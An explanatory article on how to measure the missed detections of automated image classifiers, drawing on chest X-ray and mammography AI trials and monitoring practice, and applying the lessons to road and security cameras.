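In 2022 the Commission had proposed a permanent law that would let authorities order companies to scan, even in encrypted services. The European Parliament's 2023 position excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning as their basis for negotiating with the Parliament.

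Supporters of scanning point out that people can check a match before anyone acts on it. This check can catch false alarms but not misses, because nobody opens the messages that the system doesn't flag. Critics object that laboratory tests do not establish how often a system errs on real messages. An auditor could test part of the system by adding fingerprints of harmless pictures to a test list, then cropping or compressing the pictures and counting how many still match. This would measure how well the system recognises known images, but not how many new abuse images it misses.

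### What a camera operator can copy

Road authorities can directly apply what platforms have learned about labelling. An authority that changes its definition of an offence, or retrains its reviewers, can have them label one set of images the old way and the new way before it compares this year's miss rate with last year's. It can also publish results by site, since an average may hide one bad camera. Outside advisers similarly suggested that Facebook break down its exposure rates by region, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019).

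Weighting misses by views doesn't work for these systems, because nobody views a discarded image. For a road camera, each vehicle can count once. An operator of security cameras might instead weight misses by their consequences, counting a missed gun more than a missed trespasser.

Cameras also lack user reports, since no user sees the driver in an image that a road camera deletes. On platforms, people who see a violent video can report it, and though many don't, their reports reveal some misses. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between exposure rates and confirmed user reports, so reports are still a poor substitute for sampling.

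Auditors can use sampling only where someone is allowed to look at the images. Victoria's rules appear to allow this for a limited time. If an audit there produced the same interval as YouTube's, 0.08 to 0.09 per cent, that would mean the cameras had missed between 21,000 and 24,000 offending vehicles among the 26.8 million they discarded. A simple random sample of that precision would contain at least 300,000 images, and reviewers would need more than 400 hours to look at them. A maker of smart glasses that has promised never to look at its customers' images could produce such a figure only for a panel of consenting wearers.

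## What medical imaging shows about AI that reads alone

Hospitals have long checked how well people read medical images, and they usually keep the images and the patients' records. Some AI products can now report an image as normal without a radiologist looking at it. As with a discarded input from a road camera, no person inspects the image at the time, but the hospital can look at it later, and the patient's health may eventually show whether the AI was right.

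### The older checks

Hospitals check their scanners with test objects called phantoms. For mammography, the X-ray imaging of breasts, the phantom is often a plastic block containing fibres, specks and lumps of known size. If staff can no longer see the smallest specks in the picture, the scanner needs attention. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, mention a US programme that reviews mammography providers' staff and image quality as well as their equipment.

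Double reading catches findings that one reader overlooks. In UK breast screening, two people read every mammogram, and if they disagree, a panel decides. Their readings are not always independent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied five screening services, and at four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

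In a discrepancy audit, radiologists compare reports with other readings of the same images and discuss the differences. This can reveal mistakes that a reader makes repeatedly, such as overlooking nodules behind the heart.

Follow-up can reveal disease that every reader missed. In breast screening, an interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Some of these tumours were invisible or did not yet exist at the time of the scan. But according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), estimates suggest that readers could have spotted 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram.

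Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, considered what would happen in the UK if AI reported normal chest X-rays alone. Radiologists could no longer carry out discrepancy audits, because they would not have written reports to compare with the AI's. The other checks would change too:

| Check | What it catches | If AI reports normal images alone |
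|---|---|---|
| Test object | A faulty scanner or a wrong setting | Continues, but does not test the AI |
| Second reader | A finding that one reader overlooked | Stops for images the AI calls normal |
| Discrepancy audit | Differences between a report and another reading | Stops, unless radiologists re-read some images |
| Follow-up | Disease that appears later | Continues, but takes months or years |

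Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal. They doubt that hospitals can rely on reports of harm instead, because staff report few of the problems that medical devices cause. Reading these X-rays would also keep radiologists in practice. Those who see only abnormal images may lose their sense of what a normal one looks like, and trainees need normal images to develop it.

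UK hospitals cannot yet lawfully use AI to read scans alone, because radiation regulations require a person to sign off each report. In the European Union, the Lithuanian company Oxipit already has certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays that show no abnormality. Vara, a Berlin company, has a similar certification for its breast-screening software, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

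### 63,083 X-rays in a silent trial

In a silent trial, the AI analyses live images but its answers do not affect anyone's care. Radiologists report every image as usual, so researchers can compare the AI's answers with the radiologists' reports. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial of a commercial model, Annalise CXR Enterprise, at five National Health Service hospital sites.

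The model analysed 63,083 chest X-rays of adults and classified 12,422 as normal. Other software sorted the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal. Of the X-rays the model classified as normal, about 11,670 had reports labelled normal and about 750 had reports labelled abnormal. After excluding 412 cases in which the sorting software had mislabelled the report, experts reviewed the remaining discrepancies and identified 31 clinically significant misses. If all 412 were among the 750, mislabelled reports accounted for more than half of the model's apparent misses.

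The model recognised 97 per cent of the abnormal X-rays but classified only 35 per cent of the normal ones as normal, so radiologists would still have had to read 80 per cent of all X-rays. Victoria's road cameras, by contrast, send images of only about 15 per cent of vehicles to a person.

### Two ways to state the miss rate

Storey and colleagues report a clinically significant miss rate of 0.05 per cent, which is 31 misses divided by all 63,083 X-rays. Dividing the misses by only the 12,422 X-rays that the model called normal gives a rate of 0.25 per cent, five times as high.

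Both figures are correct. A hospital manager who wants to know how many significant misses to expect among all patients needs the 0.05 per cent figure, or about 1 in 2,000. A doctor who receives a report in which the AI found nothing wrong needs the 0.25 per cent figure, or 1 in 400, as does an auditor who plans to re-read a sample of the X-rays the AI called normal.

The miss rate among all X-rays can make a bad model look safe. If a model labelled only 100 of the 63,083 X-rays normal and was wrong about 31 of those, its miss rate among all X-rays would be 0.05 per cent, although almost a third of its normal reports would be wrong.

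Neither figure is the share of significant findings that the model missed. To calculate that share, an auditor would also need to know how many X-rays in the trial showed a significant finding. The sensitivity of 97 per cent covers all abnormalities, including minor ones.

The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between products. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes an evaluation of ChestLink on 82,761 chest X-rays that clinicians had already reported. ChestLink classified 9,821 as normal. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of these, and 15 of the discrepancies were clinically significant. The published rate of 0.15 per cent is those 15 divided by the 9,821 X-rays ChestLink classified as normal.

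| | Annalise | ChestLink |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays called normal | 12,422 (20%) | 9,821 (12%) |
| Clinically significant misses | 31 | 15 |
| Share of all X-rays | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Share of X-rays called normal | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| 95% interval for that share | 0.17–0.35% | 0.09–0.25% |

ChestLink had the lower miss rate, whether misses are counted as a share of all X-rays or only of those called normal. The published rates, 0.15 per cent for ChestLink and 0.05 per cent for the other system, make ChestLink look three times worse because they use different denominators. Chance could explain the difference among X-rays called normal. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference among all X-rays, but that difference arose partly because ChestLink called a smaller share of X-rays normal and so had fewer opportunities to miss anything. The two studies may also have differed in their patients and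 in what they considered clinically significant.

### Misses that nobody disputed

A review of disagreements cannot find anything that the AI and the radiologist both missed, and radiologists do miss things. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared its findings with the reports on 25,104 X-rays and found discrepancies in 5,289. An external radiologist reviewed all the discrepancies and found 47 X-rays with clinically relevant findings missing from the original reports.

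If 1 in 500 of the 11,670 X-rays that both Annalise and the radiologists called normal also showed a significant finding that both had missed, that would add 23 misses to the 31 and raise the rate from 0.25 to more than 0.4 per cent. To find them, someone would have to re-read X-rays that nobody had disagreed about, or follow the patients.

The original report can also be wrong when it contradicts the AI. In an interview published by Oxipit, the maker of ChestLink, Dr. Aditya Kale, a radiologist who leads audits of algorithms in Birmingham, described a larger evaluation with 140,000 eligible X-rays. ChestLink and the original reports disagreed in 4 per cent of cases, but the figure fell to 1 per cent after a consultant reviewed the disagreements. Kale still wanted a period of silent use before any live deployment.

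The work needed to review disagreements between AI and radiologists varies widely. The external radiologist who checked the 5,289 discrepancies spent about three seconds on each and finished in under five hours, because most were obviously false. In another NHS trial, AI and radiologists differed on 30 per cent of 93,326 X-rays, and expert radiologists and radiographers carried out 28,000 reviews, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*.

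The audit that Nash and colleagues propose would use a much smaller sample. If the five sites in the silent trial let the AI report alone and re-read a random tenth of the X-rays it reported as normal, they would check about 1,240 a year. If the AI missed 1 in 400, they would expect to find three misses, which would give a 95 per cent interval of 0.05 to 0.7 per cent for the miss rate. That range is too wide to tell whether the rate had halved or doubled. Hospitals that use the same version of a product could pool their samples to get a more precise estimate.

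They would also have to agree on what counts as normal, since Nash and colleagues point out that there is no standard definition. One study they cite defined a normal X-ray as one without any abnormality, even a long-standing one, and put X-rays with only minor findings in a separate category called "unremarkable". A hospital that counts minor findings as misses will report a much higher miss rate than one that does not. Even a correct result may not settle what the patient needs. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan after a normal X-ray, and an AI model that receives only the image cannot take the symptoms into account.

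### Two readings of every mammogram

AITIC, a Spanish breast-screening trial, had every mammogram read in two ways. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the results for 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. In the standard reading, two radiologists examined each scan without knowing each other's decision. Under the AI strategy, scans the software classified as low risk counted as normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

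The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent. It raised the number of cancers found by 15.2 per cent, from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the number of women recalled for further tests by 14.8 per cent. The trial could not show that the increase in recalls was within its preset limit. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto gives the recall rates as 4.8 and 5.5 per cent but mistakenly says that the AI strategy met the limit. Across all 31,301 women, the increases amount to about 30 more cancers found and 220 more recalls.

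Both increases came from scans that people read, since a low-risk scan could not lead to a recall under the AI strategy. Leaving scans unread can only reduce the number of cancers found, but the extra cancers found among the other scans more than made up for any losses. The total therefore does not establish that the AI's low-risk decisions were safe. The net gain would be 30 whether the strategy lost 5 cancers among the low-risk scans and gained 35 elsewhere, or lost 30 and gained 60.

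The parallel reading lets researchers tell these cases apart. If the standard readers recalled a woman whose scan the AI had classified as low risk, and further tests found cancer, researchers could count a miss by the AI. They could do this for every low-risk scan, not just a sample. They would still not know about cancers that the standard readers also missed.

When a clinic adopts the AI strategy and stops the standard reading, it loses this source of evidence. It can still re-read a small random sample of low-risk scans, but this would reveal little. Suppose 1 in 5,000 low-risk scans shows a cancer that the standard readers would have noticed. A random sample of 2,000 would have a 67 per cent chance of containing none of these cancers. The clinic would have to re-read most of its low-risk scans to measure the miss rate, and would lose much of the saving in work.

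According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the newly certified breast-screening software from Berlin includes a system that sets and monitors a threshold for each site and tracks changes in mammography hardware and daily performance signals. Like drift tests, these measurements can show that something has changed, but they cannot show how many cancers were missed. A clinic that no longer reads the scans has to learn that mainly from the women's later health outcomes.

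### Cancers that appear later

The Swedish MASAI trial used delayed outcomes to evaluate AI-supported breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost 106,000 women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading in 2021 and 2022. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

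The researchers then counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed in the following two years:

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

An alarm record doesn't include missed cases, so follow-up is needed to count them. In the AI group, sensitivity is 338/(338 + 82), where the 82 are missed cases that were known only because of follow-up.

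The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, and the whole confidence interval was below that limit, so AI-supported screening met their criterion. The result does not establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, because the difference could be due to chance.

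The higher sensitivity is also hard to interpret. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 per cent. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. If the radiologists had missed those, the follow-up would not have counted them as misses.

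At least one radiologist read each mammogram in the MASAI trial, so it did not test AI reading mammograms alone. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

Even with perfect records, follow-up is slow and needs many patients. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the researchers published the full results in January 2026. A developer could have replaced its model several times by then. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 16 interval cancers, and chance typically moves that number up or down by four. The rate would have to rise by about half before one year's figure stood out from chance variation.

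The length of the follow-up affects the apparent sensitivity as well. Kelly and colleagues tested Google's mammography AI on the scans of 115,973 women, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016, and looked for cancers in the following 39 months. That was long enough to include each woman's next regular screening:

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Flagged by the AI on the original scan |
|---|---|---|
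| At the original screening | 876 | 91% |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25% |
| All | 2,001 | 54% |

The AI's sensitivity would have been 91 per cent if the evaluation had counted only the 876 cancers that human readers found at the original screening. This is verification bias again. Including the cancers found later lowers the figure to 54 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the first human reader. But 54 per cent understates the share of visible cancers that the AI recognised, because some of the later tumours did not yet show on the scan.

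The AI's results for the later cancers are also weaker than they look in the table. It flagged 6.5 per cent of all the women, so it would have flagged about 6.5 per cent of the later cancers even by choosing women at random. It marked the exact position of the later tumour in only 58 per cent of the interval cancers it flagged.

Follow-up records are often incomplete. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases lacked some interval cancers, so they had to add known cases to match the rates in a national system. They also swapped most women without follow-up for women who had it, which may have excluded those who find it hard to attend screening regularly.

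### A threshold that no longer fitted

While they wait for outcomes, hospitals have to use faster but less direct measurements. Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's system silently at 12 screening sites in London in the winter of 2023–24. They had chosen the initial thresholds using data from several years earlier. After about two weeks they found that the AI would have recalled far more women than the first human reader did, so they raised the thresholds:

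| | Initial threshold: AI / first reader | Adjusted threshold: AI / first reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% / 3.8% | 6.7% / 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% / 5.3% | 10.0% / 4.7% |

The target was an AI recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. The new threshold met this target at the first service but not the second.

The model could still tell cancers from normal breasts as well as before. Its AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and new scans when Kelly and colleagues judged it by the cancers found at screening. But its scores had shifted, so the old threshold flagged too many women. New equipment was one likely cause. In the older data, the model had recalled 10.9 per cent of women scanned on a newer machine, compared with 6.3 per cent of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer. The mix of patients had probably changed too, and the human readers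 had become more selective.

The problem was easy to notice because it produced too many alarms. If the scores had shifted the other way, the recall rate would have fallen, and the clinics might have welcomed the change while the AI missed more cancers. Operators should therefore investigate an unexplained fall in alarms as carefully as a rise.

A change in sensitivity would have been hard to measure directly because the 9,266 scans in the London test included only 73 cancers found at screening. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points in one group of women takes 150 to 200 such cancers, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 scans. Human readers read the same scans, so their recall rate could be compared with the AI's. If the AI had read alone, it would have been much harder to distinguish a change in the patients from a change in the model's scores.

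### Seventeen algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, uses 17 imaging algorithms that it developed itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the algorithms are monitored. Most of them outline organs or improve pictures rather than make a diagnosis, and staff review the output of all 17.

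Some of the most serious failures had simple causes. Weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain fell to zero because someone had changed the description the scanner attached to its images. The routing software no longer recognised the images and stopped sending them. An algorithm that outlines the prostate stopped running after a change to the technical infrastructure.

Cook and colleagues noticed because they count each algorithm's runs separately. The nerve-fibre algorithm normally runs about 29 times a week and the prostate algorithm about 32 times, while a body-composition algorithm runs more than 8,000 times. If the team had tracked only the total, losing either of the two less-used algorithms would have lowered it by about 0.3 per cent, and nobody would have noticed. A camera network has the same problem if it reports only the total number of images processed.

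Their system also sends an alert when a scanner model appears for the first time or when a measurement is outside its previous range. Control charts track how often radiologists accept, reject or correct the results of some algorithms. One unexpected peak came from a new user who was clicking on the wrong algorithm's results, so the team improved its training materials.

Cook and colleagues distinguish technical failures, in which the software produces no output, from algorithmic failures, in which it runs normally but the output is wrong or useless. Computers can detect technical failures, but the clinic needs people to look at the output to find algorithmic ones. For three of the algorithms that outline organs, the clinic saves the corrected outlines, which show where the software went wrong and can help train the next version. If the clinic stopped human review, its run counts would look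 the same, but it would lose these corrections.

Few hospitals have monitoring as extensive as this. In 2024, Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. Most of the radiologists' AI projects were not yet in full clinical use. They most often checked the AI by comparing its results with radiologists' reports by hand, after the fact. Automated and statistical methods were much less common. The radiologists said they lacked time and staff for monitoring and had difficulty getting colleagues to record the AI's errors consistently. Some suppliers could not explain how to monitor their products.

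The most common check, comparing the AI's output with the radiologist's report, becomes impossible if radiologists stop writing reports on normal images. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists recommends comparing the AI with pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible, and otherwise with the radiologist's report or later scans. It also advises hospitals to look for patterns in the errors, such as a type of disease that the AI consistently misses, and to take extra care after any change to the model or scanner.

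### What camera operators can use

A camera operator can run a silent trial much as a hospital does. Before a new version of the software takes over, it can run alongside the old one without affecting any decisions, and people can check a random sample of the images that either version would discard. The operator should also test the threshold at each site, since a new lens or flash could shift the model's scores as the newer mammography machine did.

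The distinction between the two miss rates matters less for most cameras. The chest X-ray model called only 20 per cent of images normal, but Victoria's cameras discard the images of 85 per cent of vehicles. If the cameras missed 26,800 offences, the miss rate would be 0.1 per cent of vehicles whose images were discarded and 0.085 per cent of all vehicles. Both rates would be far lower than the share of offences missed, about 12 per cent.

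Follow-up is much harder to copy, because a patient with a missed cancer will often return to a doctor, while a driver whose phone the camera missed usually drives on. Some other systems do produce delayed outcomes. A customer may return a faulty product that a factory camera passed, or a shop may discover a theft that its security camera did not flag. Like interval cancers, these cases don't include every miss, and some were never visible to the camera. But they can reveal an error that every automated check shared.

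An operator can learn from such a case only if it can trace the case to an image, or at least to a record of the decision. Hospitals can retrieve an old X-ray because they store it under the patient's name. Victoria's regulations require most rejected images to be deleted within 24 hours. A factory can more easily keep pictures of its products for as long as customers may return them. Where privacy rules prevent an operator from keeping images, it can still record the time, camera, model score and software version for each decision, as long as these records do not identify anyone. They would show whether the camera was working and which software version was running, but not what was in the image.

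Hospitals also follow record-keeping rules that camera operators could adopt. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required healthcare providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and similar images. The inventory must include the software's current version and year of installation. A year would be too vague for a network of cameras, so its inventory should give the exact date of each change on each camera.

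Medical-device makers have a legal duty to monitor their products after sale. The Royal College of Radiologists tells hospitals to report to the national regulator any incident that injured or almost injured someone, or that affected their diagnosis or treatment. An independent commission has recommended continuous monitoring of medical AI in use and public access to safety information, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. commission publishes blueprint for regulating AI in healthcare*. Most camera operators have no comparable duty to report a miss. A government that buys an AI camera system could use the contract to require the supplier to report every confirmed miss, the software version involved and how many other cameras use it.
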